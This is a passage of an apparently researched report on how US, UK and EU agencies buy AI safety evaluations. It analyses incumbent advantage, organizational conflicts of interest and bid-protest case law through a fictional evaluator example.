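# Incumbent advantage and shaped requirements in government purchases of AI evaluations

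## How governments buy AI safety evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all run such tests on the most capable models, and all three buy some of the test material from companies, non-profit research groups and consultancies. These are legally ordinary public purchases, subject to the same rules as laboratory supplies or management advice. Some of those rules limit how far a supplier may help to define what the government then buys. These limits are hard to follow for AI evaluations because few organisations know how to build a good test, so an agency that wants to know what to ask for will often have to consult one of them.

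### What an evaluation contract delivers

The products vary a good deal. In late 2024 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a list of what it might want from a contractor on chemical and biological risks. It included question-and-answer sets that software can give a model and mark automatically, and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. It also included human uplift studies, in which researchers give non-experts a difficult laboratory procedure, let some of them use an AI system, and compare the two groups' performance. NIST specified "peaceful proxy" tasks, which are harmless procedures that require skills similar to those used in dangerous ones. A few weeks later, NIST's notice on hacking abilities added cyber ranges (artificial computer networks that a model can attack safely) and data on how long human experts need for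 the same tasks.

The European Commission buys the work that defines a test as well as the test itself. Its tender *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* asked contractors to run workshops that would produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds, and to build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. A risk model, also called a threat model, describes who could do harm with an AI system and by what steps. A threshold is the result at which the buyer will treat a model as dangerous enough to act on. FAR.AI, a research organisation, won the part of the tender on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it will supply threat models, benchmarks (standardised tests) and assessments of leading AI models. The threat model determines which questions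 are worth asking and the threshold determines which answers matter, so whoever supplies both has already written part of the test's specification.

Governments could in principle do all this themselves, and they do some of it. NIST lists cyber and computational biology evaluations among the work of its own AI centre. Staffing is one constraint. When the centre advertised for someone to design and run biological evaluations, NIST used a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". Uplift studies also need laboratories and volunteers, which a standards body may not have to spare.

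Governments have another reason to commission tests instead of using published ones, which is that they can keep the questions secret. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell, head of policy at the data company Scale AI, says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a trustworthy test has to consist of questions that are new to every model. Scale sells such tests, but his point is sound because a model trained on the answers will score well whatever its abilities. However, secrecy gives the firm that wrote the questions an advantage in the next competition, because it knows them all and the agency will normally withhold them from rival bidders as well as from AI developers.

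### Three public buyers

In the United States the buyer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST dates its re-establishment as CAISI to June 2025. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* records that it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, around the time of a presidential order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". The center's scientists decide what they need, but a NIST contracting officer, the official with legal authority to commit the government, runs the purchase and signs the contract.

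Similarly, in Britain the AI Security Institute tests models, while its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the contracting authority. The ministry buys more than tests. In one notice, DSIT (2025) commissioned an outside review of the Institute's methods for assessing risk.

The European Commission's AI Office differs from both because it enforces a statute, the EU's AI Act. The Commission explains in its notice for the same tender that the Act lets the Office monitor compliance and evaluate general-purpose AI models, and lets the Commission restrict a model's availability or ask a provider to reduce a risk. A contractor's test can therefore contribute to a decision against a company. The suppliers overlap across the Atlantic. SecureBio (2026), an American biosecurity group in the FAR.AI consortium, also builds biological tests for CAISI.

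Some arrangements resemble government purchases of evaluations but are not. Scale AI developed its chemistry benchmark with CAISI under a research partnership, in which the parties share work without a competition for a contract. CAISI also helps the General Services Administration, the US government's central buying agency, test AI products before civil servants use them, but there the government is buying the products rather than the evaluations. AI companies that hire their own auditors, as several promised to do under the White House accord of September 2026, are private buyers to whom public procurement law does not apply.

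### One purchase, step by step

NIST's purchase of chemical and biological evaluations in 2024 and 2025 went through most of the possible steps of a competitive federal purchase, and an outside firm can affect the outcome at each step.

NIST began with market research, in which an agency finds out what suppliers can offer. It gave firms until 13 November 2024 to describe their abilities in up to 15 pages. It wanted evidence of previous work on the chemical or biological risks of leading AI models, and did not count experience of assessing AI for healthcare or drug development. It also asked for the prices of similar work, to help with budgeting, and for anything else it should consider "in developing its minimum specifications". NIST (2025) repeated that last request in a notice on AI models that write software and do AI research. Replies can therefore influence both the budget and the content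 of the work, and agencies do not normally publish them.

Firms can influence requirements even earlier, through the methods that a whole field adopts. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* to public comment. Anyone may comment, including firms that run uplift studies, and a later contract could well cite the finished text.

Next the agency writes its requirement, a statement of what it needs, usually in a document called a statement of work. If a possible bidder has influenced the content, it is a shaped requirement. For example, an experienced firm might advise in good faith that an uplift study with fewer than 200 participants cannot detect a realistic effect. If the agency then makes 200 the minimum, it excludes every laboratory that cannot recruit that many, even if the advice is correct.

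NIST then requested quotations. *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) described the work as a new requirement with no incumbent supplier. NIST publicly answered prospective bidders' questions in three amendments. A fourth changed the statement of work and the instructions to bidders, and extended the deadline. The final deadline was 17 June 2025. Bidders can also use questions at this stage to influence the purchase, but they do so openly, since every competitor can read the answers.

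The agency then scores the bids, a step that procurement texts call "evaluation" (not to be confused with the evaluation of AI models). NIST used a simplified procedure for commercial services, which gives the contracting officer wide discretion over how to compare offers. A firm influences its score mainly through its bid and its record, and the easiest way to build a record of testing AI models for biological risk is to do it for a government. An agency short of specialists may also want outsiders to help read the bids, but federal law allows it to pay them for this only when it cannot readily find qualified government staff.

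On 14 August 2025, nine months after the market research closed, NIST made awards to five organisations, and it announced them the next day. Each received a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for future orders but does not promise any work. CAISI still had to choose which tests to order and from whom, and its suppliers were well placed to make suggestions.

A firm that thinks the process unlawful can file a bid protest with the agency itself, with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress, or with the US Court of Federal Claims. GAO must decide within 100 days and can only recommend a remedy, although agencies nearly always comply. The court can issue binding orders. The protester must be an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest, so a biologist who merely thinks the test is badly designed has no standing. Anyone who objects to a flaw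 visible in the call for bids must go to GAO before the deadline for offers. In Europe, challenges go to court. The EU's General Court reviews the Commission's contracts, and in England the High Court hears challenges to DSIT.

The last stage of the buying process is renewal. The first ordering period of NIST's agreements ended on 17 August 2026, and the agreements allow four more one-year periods, so they could run until August 2030 without a new call for bids. AI tests become outdated quickly because newer models soon answer most of the questions correctly. The organisation that runs a test is likely to be the first to notice this and to have a view on what should replace it.

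### An invented example

In a fictional and deliberately simple case, a US agency holds an open competition for a test of biological misuse, and an evaluator called Calder wins. Calder writes 300 questions on laboratory work that could help someone produce a dangerous virus, together with a marking key, and the agency keeps both secret. During the contract, the agency asks Calder to advise on thresholds as one of its paid tasks. Calder recommends treating a model as a concern once it outscores the median member of a panel of trained virologists, and the agency accepts.

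Two years later the agency opens a second competition. The winner will replace the questions that have become too easy, run the test on new models and report which of them cross the threshold. Calder bids, and so does Rusk, a laboratory with equally good virologists that has never worked for the agency. Agency staff wrote the second statement of work themselves, and none of them tried to favour Calder.

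Calder nevertheless has a trained team and knows what the work costs. It has also read the secret questions, seen how earlier models answered them, and proposed the threshold against which the winner will report. Under American law, some of these are ordinary incumbent advantages, which come from having done the work, and an agency may leave them alone. Others may be unfair competitive advantages, which the agency has to avoid, neutralise or mitigate. A small change in the facts can change which category an item falls into. Calder's pairing of roles is realistic, since the European tender combines work on thresholds with the building of evaluation tools.

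### Which American rules apply in December 2026

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal purchases. It is undergoing its first comprehensive rewrite since 1984, and three versions now matter.

The version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in the Code of Federal Regulations has not been repealed, and most of the protest decisions on incumbents and conflicts of interest interpret its wording.

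In practice, however, agencies have largely replaced it with class deviations, which are formal permissions to depart from the FAR for a whole category of purchases. After a presidential order in April 2025, the FAR Council, which issues the regulation, began to post model replacement text for each part and said agencies should adopt it within 30 days. Virtually all of them have done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The version that covers NIST is the Commerce Department's *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06*, which replaced fourteen earlier memoranda with one deviation for Parts 1 to 53 of the FAR. Some parts took effect in the summer of 2025 and most on 15 January 2026.

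The change affects several of the steps above. Contracting officers no longer have a prescribed list of market research techniques, and the Commerce Department suggests expert panels or "reverse industry days", at which firms explain their business to officials. Both would bring evaluators closer to the drafting of requirements. The simplified procedure for commercial services, which NIST used in 2025 under Part 13, has moved to Part 12. The Commerce text omits a pending rewrite of the rules on organizational conflicts of interest, which cover firms whose other work biases their advice or gives them an unfair edge. The department has left that rewrite for later policy. Deviations cannot override statutes, so the Competition in Contracting Act, which creates the general duty to compete purchases, still binds every agency.

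The third version is still only a proposal. On 23 June 2026 the FAR Council published four proposed rules, which cover competition, planning, market research and protests, among other subjects. National Law Review's *FAR Council Launches “Revolutionary” Overhaul* (2026) describes the core protest framework as largely intact, though a firm that protests to the agency itself could in some cases see a redacted copy of the decision that chose the winner. Four more proposed rules followed on 18 September, on commercial buying, negotiated contracts, contractor qualifications and options. They would remove the FAR's general five-year limit on the length of contracts, although limits in statutes would stay (National Law Review, 2026). An evaluator already under contract could then go longer before others may compete for the work.

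Comments on the September rules closed on 19 October. Four of the twelve planned rules were still to come, including the one for Part 11, which covers how agencies describe their needs and is the part closest to shaped requirements. MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) quotes Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, as saying on 9 November that the rewrite was "in the middle of being completed". No final rule appears to have come out by early December. A NIST contracting officer who bought an AI evaluation today would therefore work from the Commerce deviation. A rival who protested would argue from that text and the statutes behind it, using older decisions as a guide where the wording has survived.

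## The advantage of already doing the work

American law does not require a federal agency to neutralise an advantage that a bidder gained by doing the work, unless the advantage results from preferential treatment or other unfair action by the government. Evaluators that lose a contract to the firm already holding it often complain that the competition was uneven, but that alone is not enough. GAO and the Court of Federal Claims have repeated this rule for decades with little change in wording, in cases involving computer support, military clinics and a biodefence laboratory.

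### Where the rule comes from

The text of the FAR gives the rule little support. The passage that GAO usually cites concerns development contracts, in which a firm develops a product that the government may later buy. The Court of Federal Claims, in *ARINC Engineering Services, LLC v. United States* (2007), quoted its statement that the developer's competitive advantage is "an unavoidable one that is not considered unfair". GAO and the court apply the same idea to services of every kind.

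The wording judges most often borrow comes from GAO's *Snell Enterprises, Inc* (2002). Snell and Impact each ran computer systems for part of the Defense Department's internal information service. When the department merged their work into one contract, Snell objected that only Impact knew the full scope and cost of the combined job. GAO replied that a previous contract does not by itself create an unfair advantage, and that agencies generally do not have to eliminate advantages such as technical expertise or first-hand knowledge of costs. Snell had the same kind of advantage over outsiders for its own part of the work.

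The Court of Federal Claims' line of cases on incumbent advantage goes back to a telephone contract. In 1998 the General Services Administration wanted one supplier of local telecommunications in the New York area, where Bell Atlantic was the incumbent. Nextgov's *Protest delays N.Y. telecom buy* (1998) reports that WinStar, a wireless company, filed a complaint with the court before bids were due. WinStar argued that only Bell Atlantic owned facilities across the whole area, so every other bidder would have to resell another company's service for part of it. It also argued that choosing a single winner made this disadvantage worse.

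Judges still cite the opinion that followed. Cohen Seglias' *Competitive Advantage* (2018), a law firm's digest of the case law, quotes a 2016 decision that relies on it. Under that decision, agencies need not neutralise advantages that bidders enjoy "simply because of their own particular circumstances rather than any government action". Bell Atlantic's network was such a circumstance, but the General Services Administration had chosen the size of the area and the number of winners, and WinStar was objecting to those choices as much as to the network. The buyer's description of the job can make an incumbent's lead decisive, and a protester may do better to challenge the description than the lead.

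### Protests that failed

GAO's *Onsite Health Inc* (2013) concerned medical and dental services for military reservists and other defence staff. The incumbent, Logistics Health, bid $749 million and scored higher on quality than Onsite, which bid $786 million. Onsite objected that Logistics Health had developed a process for mental health assessments during the old contract and already knew that the agency would approve it. Other bidders had to design a process without knowing whether the agency would approve it.

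GAO did not dispute that this was an advantage. It denied the protest because Logistics Health had developed the process itself while performing its duties, and the agency had done nothing improper to help it. Onsite also had plenty of information, including the agency's answers to bidders' questions, the relevant statute and a public Pentagon memorandum. If it needed more, it could have challenged the call for bids in time. An evaluator whose test methods an agency already trusts is in a similar position to Logistics Health.

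The work in GAO's *Lovelace Scientific and Technical Services* (2016) was closer to biological testing. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted a contractor to run its national biodefence laboratory in Maryland. It received two bids and chose the incumbent, an institute of the research organisation Battelle, at about $481 million. Lovelace, which had bid about $460 million, made two allegations.

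One of Lovelace's complaints concerned Battelle's inside knowledge. DHS had refused to give Lovelace a list of current positions by job type and experience, and the officials who scored the bids then praised Battelle's proposal for drawing on its experience of running the laboratory. GAO dismissed the complaint about the refusal because Lovelace should have raised it before the deadline for bids, and treated the rest as ordinary incumbent advantage.

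Lovelace's other allegation was preferential treatment, based on an email between officials. One official suggested recording whether Lovelace's past contracts had involved classified work, because that would expose a "glaring hole" in a bid whose managers lacked clearances. Lovelace thought the officials were building a case against it, but GAO thought it at least as likely that they were documenting a real weakness. The official who made the final choice had not seen the email and found the same weakness independently. A protester must prove bias with clear and convincing evidence and also show that the bias damaged its chances, and an awkward email will rarely do both.

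In GAO's *Millennium Corporation, Inc* (2016), the incumbent, Systek, was only a subcontractor. It had spent two years helping an office in the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) prepare purchases. Systek won the next contract at $5.8 million over Millennium's bid of $4.7 million, partly because it proposed one system to replace several spreadsheets and databases. Systek said in its bid that it understood the department's "current and planned" processes, and Millennium argued that this was an admission that Systek had seen confidential plans.

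GAO found no evidence of that. The department had kept all contractors out of planning the purchase and scoring the bids. It had also checked a log showing that Systek had not worked on this purchase, and it had given every bidder the user guides to its systems. Millennium could not name any non-public document or fact that Systek had used.

A later VA purchase is probably the best analogue for AI evaluation, because the department was buying independent checks that software does what it should (verification and validation). PubKGroup's *Where Does GAO Draw the Line Between an Unequal Access OCI* summarises the protest by the losing bidder, EM Key Solutions. The winner's subcontractor had already advised on software in the same finance programme, and what it learned there had undoubtedly helped the bid. GAO still called this a normal incumbent advantage, because the subcontractor had not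 seen any of the agency's confidential information about choosing a winner.

Most of these protesters had identified a real advantage but could not show that the agency had created it unfairly. Raytheon's dispute with the Air Force over a radar contract is an example of unfair help, although the case was not about incumbency. After Raytheon won the contract, the Air Force reopened the bidding. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the reopening in *Raytheon Company v. United States* because the Air Force had given competing bidders unequal information.

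Even direct help may not matter if the recipient could easily have found the information elsewhere. In the Snell dispute, the agency admitted giving two competitors the names and home telephone numbers of Snell's staff. GAO did not object, because Impact already knew the staff and could have obtained their numbers by other means, and the other competitor had not named any of them in its offer.

The rule also has a limit that applies even without favouritism, which is that bidders must have enough information to compete on a relatively equal basis. The Court of Federal Claims' *Jacobs Technology Inc. v. USA* records that GAO sustained a protest by IBM partly on this ground and recommended that US Special Operations Command amend its call for bids. A newcomer that cannot tell what the job involves may therefore have a good objection to the call for bids, even when it has no good objection to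 the incumbent.

### The case for leaving the advantage alone

GAO and the courts seldom defend the rule at length. Taken together, their scattered reasons are that competitors always differ, that experience is valuable to the buyer, and that removing its effects would waste it. Each of these premises is open to objection.

GAO's standard example of an unavoidable difference between competitors is size. In a 2006 decision that Cohen Seglias summarises, it observed that every contractor has its own market position and that a large firm has economies of scale that a small one lacks. If agencies had to offset every such difference, they could hardly hold a competition.

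The objection is that incumbency, unlike size, comes from the government, which awards the firm a contract and pays for what it then learns. Bell Atlantic's network fits the phrase "their own particular circumstances" better than a skill acquired on federal money does. A defender can answer that the FAR acknowledges government funding of development and still treats the resulting advantage as fair, and that the incumbent usually had to win its first contract against rivals. This answer is good if the first contract was open to competition, but weaker if the firm got its start through a direct award or a research partnership, as some AI evaluators do. None of the protests above was decided on how the incumbent first got the work.

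In ARINC, the court observed that an agency may consider an incumbent's relevant experience, and it cited GAO's view that a firm with a good record lowers the risk of failure. More recently, a losing bidder complained that an agency had credited the winner merely for being the incumbent. PubKGroup's *Protester Was Inherently Disadvantaged by the Awardee's Incumbent Status* reports that the court found nothing improper in this, because incumbency was relevant to what the agency had asked for.

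However, experience is an imperfect sign of quality, as the ARINC case shows. A small business called Quantum had apparently never worked on either of the two Army systems, while ARINC had experience relevant to both. The Army still rated Quantum's plan for the main task above ARINC's. In AI evaluation, there is further reason for doubt because tests become outdated so quickly. A team that has spent two years refining one method may be slow to notice abilities that the method does not detect, and a newcomer might find them. These are reasons for an agency to give experience less weight when it scores bids, as the rule allows, but they do not show that it must help newcomers.

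The claim about waste is the weakest of the three. An agency that handicapped the incumbent, or ignored its experience, could pay a new firm to learn the same lessons. But an agency can also narrow the gap by telling the other bidders more, which leaves the incumbent's skills intact. In the Snell case, the call for bids listed the staff positions and hours the work needed, which cost the agency little. The law permits such steps but doesn't require them, and GAO has even accepted a NASA scoring method that evened out certain costs, as Jackson Kelly's *Incumbents Beware* explains. An agency buying AI evaluations can share less with bidders because it has to keep its tests secret.

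These reasons make a good case for letting an incumbent keep the benefit of its skill, but a poor one for letting it keep to itself facts that the agency could have told everyone. The law is stricter about some of those facts.

### Unequal access to information

A firm has unequal access to information when it obtains non-public information through government work and could use it to win a later contract. This is one of the recognised types of organizational conflict of interest, and contracting officers have to look for it. The Court of Federal Claims listed four points that courts examine when a protester challenges a contracting officer's decision that no such conflict exists:

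1. The other bidder had non-public information that was unavailable to the protester.
2. The information was useful for preparing a bid for this particular contract.
3. The resulting advantage was unfair.
4. The protester suffered from not having the information, which lawyers call prejudice.

The third point is the hardest, because ordinary incumbents also have useful nonpublic information. The court looked for "something more than mere incumbency" and gave three examples. The firm may have been so embedded in the agency that it understood its operations better than a typical contractor would. It may have obtained materials related to the specification or work statement for the purchase in dispute. Or the agency may have given it some other preferred treatment.

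On the fourth point, the protester does not have to prove that the information improved its rival's bid, because the court presumes that it did. The government can still win on this point if the record shows that the protester's bid had other faults that made the missing information irrelevant.

ARINC failed on every point it contested, and the court called its challenge "short on specifics and long on innuendo". The Army wanted a contractor to combine two systems carried on Humvees, a mobile command post for missile defence and a set of satellite communications equipment. BAE won the contract. It had already worked on the command post under another contract, and ARINC said this had given BAE technical data and early knowledge of the plan to combine the systems. The contracting officer found that ARINC already had virtually the same data, because it had worked on an improved version of the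 command post. The Army had talked to its contractors about combining the systems only in general terms and had never funded the work. ARINC scored low largely because it misread the task and mostly offered to repackage the two systems instead of integrating them.

Three years later, in *PAI Corporation v. United States* (2010), the Federal Circuit confirmed that it will leave much to the contracting officer. The case concerned support services for the Energy Department office that transports nuclear weapons. The winner, a small business called ITP, had brought in the incumbent, Wackenhut, as its subcontractor. A losing bidder, PAI, argued that both firms held non-public information from their existing contracts.

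The contracting officer agreed that they did, but found that the information had no competitive value. ITP's information went out of date quickly. Wackenhut's was irrelevant to two of the three sample tasks for bidders, and other material in the call for bids offset it on the third. The department had also put the old contract and a year of labour hours on a public website. The court accepted all this and held that the FAR obliges an officer to avoid, neutralise or mitigate only a "significant potential conflict", meaning one that gives a bidder a substantial and unfair advantage through information that others may not have. Officers have considerable discretion to decide what is significant, and need not write a formal plan for conflicts that they judge to be minor.

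PAI leaves some doubt about ARINC. The ARINC court presumed harm because contracting officers must deal with apparent conflicts as well as actual ones, but the appeals court in PAI later held that officers need not mitigate a merely apparent conflict. The appeals court did not discuss the presumption of harm, and protesters can still rely on it. They must first either persuade the contracting officer that the conflict was significant or show that no reasonable officer could conclude otherwise.

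#### Hard facts

GAO and both courts require "hard facts" to prove a conflict, and will not act on inference or suspicion. In the Snell case, the protester also believed that Impact had helped write the new work statement, because the document mentioned Windows 2000 and future projects and described the work by task, where older versions had described it by job. GAO called this suspicion, because the responsible official had stated clearly that Impact took no part. Systek's boast about its knowledge was not enough either, and in PAI the court gave no weight to the mere existence of earlier contracts.

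The standard is hard to meet because the facts are usually in other parties' files. GAO does decide many cases under protective orders, which let approved lawyers see confidential records that their clients may not. In ARINC, the judge ordered the government and BAE to search again for records of their discussions, and they produced a handful of emails. But a firm has to know roughly what it is looking for before it files, and a losing AI evaluator might not know that a particular test took place.

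#### Information that crosses the line

*Subpart 9.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lists two kinds of information that make an advantage unfair. One is proprietary information, such as a competitor's prices or trade secrets, that a contractor obtained from an official without proper authorisation. The other is source selection information, such as the agency's scoring plans or rankings of bids, that is relevant to the contract and would help the bidder but is not available to everyone. GAO's list in Millennium also included "sensitive" information, and the cases below show that a bidder can win a protest over ordinary operational data if it is detailed enough.

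Information loses this protection if its owner gave it away freely. Snell complained that Impact had seen its network documents. GAO would not treat them as secret because Snell had supplied them voluntarily and without marking them as proprietary.

A proposed rewrite of the conflict-of-interest rules, which the Commerce Department has not yet adopted, would define unequal access more precisely. The Federal Register (2025) published the proposal that January, and Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules* reproduces the definition. A firm would have unequal access if the government provided it with information that was not available to all potential bidders and would help it win the contract. If the definition took effect, protesters would have to argue about whether the government had "provided" information that a contractor generated for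 itself.

### Protests that succeeded

Courts most often compare other cases to GAO's *Johnson Controls World Services, Inc.* (2001). The Army was buying support services for an installation, and Johnson Controls lost to a company whose proposed subcontractor already worked there. The call for bids gave the total number of weapons on the base and of repairs in a year, but the subcontractor had access to a database that showed how many of each weapon there were and which part had gone into each repair.

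It also helped manage the installation's support activities, so it saw far more of the Army's business than a normal supplier would. No meaningful procedures separated the staff who had this information from the staff who prepared the bid. GAO sustained the protest, along with a separate objection that the subcontractor would have impaired objectivity because of recommendations it would make under its other work. The court in ARINC distinguished the case because BAE had no such specific non-public information and was not embedded in the Army.

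Crowell & Moring's *Likely OCI Due to Unequal Information Access Yields PI* (2011) reports that Alon won a government contract after an earlier one had given it access to a database containing its competitor NetStar-1's job categories and full hourly rates. A company with those figures can estimate its rival's bid. The people who prepared Alon's price later swore that they had not seen the data, but the Court of Federal Claims found their statements insufficient and temporarily stopped the contract. In *NetStar-1 Government Consulting, Inc. v. United States* (2011), the court then ruled for NetStar-1 on the merits because the agency had failed to identify the conflict of interest in time or to mitigate it.

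Agencies have also lost because they investigated too narrowly. GAO sustained a protest by DSFG, a company concerned about a man who had managed independent checks on the Education Department's EDUCATE computer system for another firm. The agency asked only whether he had passed DSFG's proprietary information to SRA, a competitor, and not whether other useful, non-public information he had seen in the same job could create a conflict. In the Court of Federal Claims case *Ernst & Young, LLP v. USA* (2018), the contracting officer broke the rules by failing to identify, evaluate and mitigate a significant case of unequal access before making the award.

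In the Johnson Controls and NetStar-1 cases, the protester could identify a particular database and describe its contents. The DSFG and EM Key disputes both concerned independent checking of software, but their results differed because the agency in DSFG had itself listed non-public information that the manager could have used.

### Five cases from AI evaluation

The decided cases have usually treated what a firm learned by doing its own task as an ordinary advantage, as with Logistics Health's assessment process. They have tended to treat an advantage as unfair when it came from the agency letting the firm see other firms' data or the agency's wider business. None of these cases concerned an AI evaluation, so the classifications below are made by analogy, and a contracting officer could reasonably disagree with some of them. Calder, the fictional evaluator from the previous section, is bidding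 again for its biological test against Rusk, a newcomer.

**Staff know-how** is the easiest case, and almost certainly an ordinary advantage. Calder's scientists have learned how to write questions that a model cannot answer from a textbook, how many attempts a model should get, and how long a virologist needs to check an answer. In the Snell decision, GAO named technical expertise and knowledge of costs as advantages that an agency generally need not offset, and it makes no difference that the government paid for the learning. The answer could change if a Calder employee had worked inside the agency and helped run its whole testing programme, because that employee would resemble the subcontractor at the Army installation.

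**Unpublished test items** are harder to classify. Knowing the secret questions would help Calder bid, because the next contractor has to replace the easy ones. Rusk knows only the topic and the number of questions, so it is about as well informed as Johnson Controls was about the weapons. But Calder wrote the questions, which makes them more like Logistics Health's process, and the government would not have "provided" them under the proposed federal definition. They are therefore probably an ordinary incumbent advantage. Rusk would do better to argue that the call for bids does not describe the existing test well enough for anyone else to price the work.

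However, if the agency has given Calder questions that another evaluator or the agency's own staff wrote, and the new contract builds on them, Calder's access is probably unfair because it came only from the agency.

**Earlier results on unreleased models** could be an ordinary incumbent advantage or an unfair one. A developer may let a government test a model before the public can use it, and the results show which questions still separate strong models from weak ones. Calder got the results of its own test by doing its own task, so that advantage is probably ordinary. If the agency also showed it other evaluators' results, that looks like the database in the Johnson Controls case. The information may not stay useful for long. Once the developer releases the model, Rusk can test it too, and the contracting officer in PAI discounted ITP's knowledge because it went out of date quickly. That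 argument would be weaker if the agency held the competition while the model was still unreleased, or if bidders had to propose tests for the next model in the same series.

**Access to a developer's model under a confidentiality agreement** can be an ordinary or an unfair advantage, depending mainly on how the evaluator obtained it. If Calder negotiated the access privately, for work unconnected with the government, the advantage comes from its own circumstances and is probably ordinary. If the developer cooperated because Calder held a federal contract, the advantage may be unfair. Snell depended partly on a FAR provision for this situation, under which a contractor that uses the leverage of its contract to obtain another company's proprietary information may gain an unfair advantage "unless restrictions are imposed".

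The confidentiality agreement can supply those restrictions. The same provision requires a contractor with access to another company's proprietary data to agree with the owner to protect it from unauthorised use. If the agreement lets Calder use what it learns only for the current contract, Calder may not use it to prepare a bid, and its remaining advantage is mostly experience. If the agreement only forbids disclosure, Calder must keep the information from Rusk but can use it in its own bid, which is probably an unfair advantage where the information would help a bidder.

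**Knowledge of how the agency sets thresholds** is the advantage most likely to be unfair. Some of this knowledge is harmless. Calder may have noticed that officials prefer comparisons with human experts, and Logistics Health knew what its agency would approve. But the agency may also have internal papers on which results it will treat as dangerous, what it plans to test next and how much uncertainty it will accept. A bidder that has read them can design its offer around requirements that other bidders haven't seen. If the papers also show how officials will score the bids, they are source selection information, and the advantage is unfair under the FAR.

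Rusk would still need hard facts, such as a record that Calder attended the meetings or received the papers. Calder's boast that it understands the agency's plans would not be enough. In the fictional case, Rusk has stronger evidence because the agency paid Calder to recommend the threshold and then adopted it. This supports a different objection, about Calder's part in writing the terms of the competition as well as what Calder knows.

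## Bidders that helped write the requirement

American law is much stricter about Calder's advice on the threshold than about its experience. Experience gives an incumbent a head start over its rivals, but a firm that helped write the requirement may have influenced what counts as a good bid.

Giving the other bidders more information does not solve this problem, because a requirement that suits one firm still suits it after everyone has read it. The agency may also be harmed, since it asked for advice on what to buy and may have received a description of what the adviser sells. For example, an evaluator that has spent years writing question sets will probably believe they are the best test and recommend them in good faith.

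A firm that wrote the work statement therefore may not compete unless it fits an exception, whereas an incumbent may compete unless its advantage is unfair. The stricter rule is a drawback for agencies because the firms best able to advise them on AI tests are also the ones they would most like to hire.

### The three kinds of conflict

Lawyers sort organizational conflicts of interest into three kinds, following GAO's *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995), usually known as Aetna after one of the protesters. The Department of Defense credited Aetna with defining the types when it later proposed its own conflict rules.

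The case concerned a contract worth more than $2.5 billion to manage health care for military families and retirees in California and Hawaii. A consultancy, Lewin-VHI, helped the agency draft key parts of the call for bids and played a major role in scoring the cost proposals. One bidder, QualMed, then proposed a sister company of Lewin-VHI as its subcontractor for mental health care, at about $183 million. The agency's lawyer approved a plan for managing the conflict the day after he reviewed it. He did not check the facts in it, which came from the two sister companies.

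Under the plan, Lewin-VHI left the scoring of one part of the mental health bids to another consultant. But Lewin-VHI's staff challenged the scores in meetings, and some of them changed. Officials considered QualMed and a rival practically tied, and chose QualMed. GAO sustained the protests and recommended that the agency end QualMed's contract and award one to the bidder offering the best value.

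GAO distinguished unequal access to information, described in the previous section, from biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. Biased ground rules arise when a firm has helped set the terms of another contract, for example by writing the specification, and could tilt the competition towards itself, deliberately or not. A firm has impaired objectivity if its work could require it to judge itself or a related company, as Lewin-VHI did.

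Calder could have all three conflicts at once. Suppose the agency let it read internal papers on future testing plans, and a third of its income comes from testing unreleased models for an AI developer called Orrin. There may be unequal access, because Rusk has not read the papers, and biased ground rules, because Calder's advice on the threshold became a term of the second contract. Calder's objectivity may also be impaired, because the winner must report which models cross the threshold, and Calder might hesitate to report a client.

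Each conflict needs its own remedy. Showing Rusk the papers would fix the unequal access but leave the threshold unchanged. If officials set a new threshold from scratch, they would remove the biased ground rules, but Calder would still have a client to protect. If Calder gave up Orrin's business, the agency could trust Calder's report on Orrin's model, but Calder would still be bidding on terms it had helped write.

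#### Evaluators that also work for AI developers

Impaired objectivity mainly harms the buyer, which may receive a biased report, although a losing bidder can protest it. The closest parallels to Calder and Orrin come from other industries. In 2006 GAO sustained a protest by Alion, which had lost a contract to advise the Defense Information Systems Agency on the use of radio spectrum. The winner was a division of ITT, which made and sold spectrum-dependent products. Its advice could therefore affect its own products, its competitors' products and its customers' equipment, and the agency had not reasonably considered the extent of that conflict.

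In an earlier case, the contractor SAIC protested the Environmental Protection Agency's award of a contract to Lockheed Martin, whose own activities were subject to environmental regulation. The agency acknowledged that this could create a conflict of interest in some tasks but did not consider it when choosing the winner. GAO found that the agency had failed in its duty to identify and evaluate potential conflicts.

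Evaluators differ from ITT and Lockheed because they sell tests, not the models being tested. An evaluator might argue that it learned to test models by working for developers, and that a rule against such work would leave the government with few experienced suppliers. The argument has some merit, and the FAR requires a contracting officer to act only if a conflict is significant. The share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from a developer is a reasonable guide to significance. One small job for Orrin is unlikely to sway Calder, but work that brings in a third of its revenue could. Calder might also be biased against Orrin's competitors, since a harsh report on their models would help its client.

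In one example in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor helps an agency design a licensing system and process applications. The contractor should not advise any applicant during that work or for a reasonable time afterwards. CAISI does not license AI models, so the example does not fit exactly, but it would fit better if the government began using test results to decide which models companies may release.

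The FAR also has a rule on "evaluation services", meaning the scoring of bids. An agency may not hire a contractor to score the contractor's own offers or a competitor's without safeguards. This rule could matter if an agency used an AI evaluator's test results to choose among AI products and the evaluator or a competitor was offering one of them.

### What the rule on drafting covers

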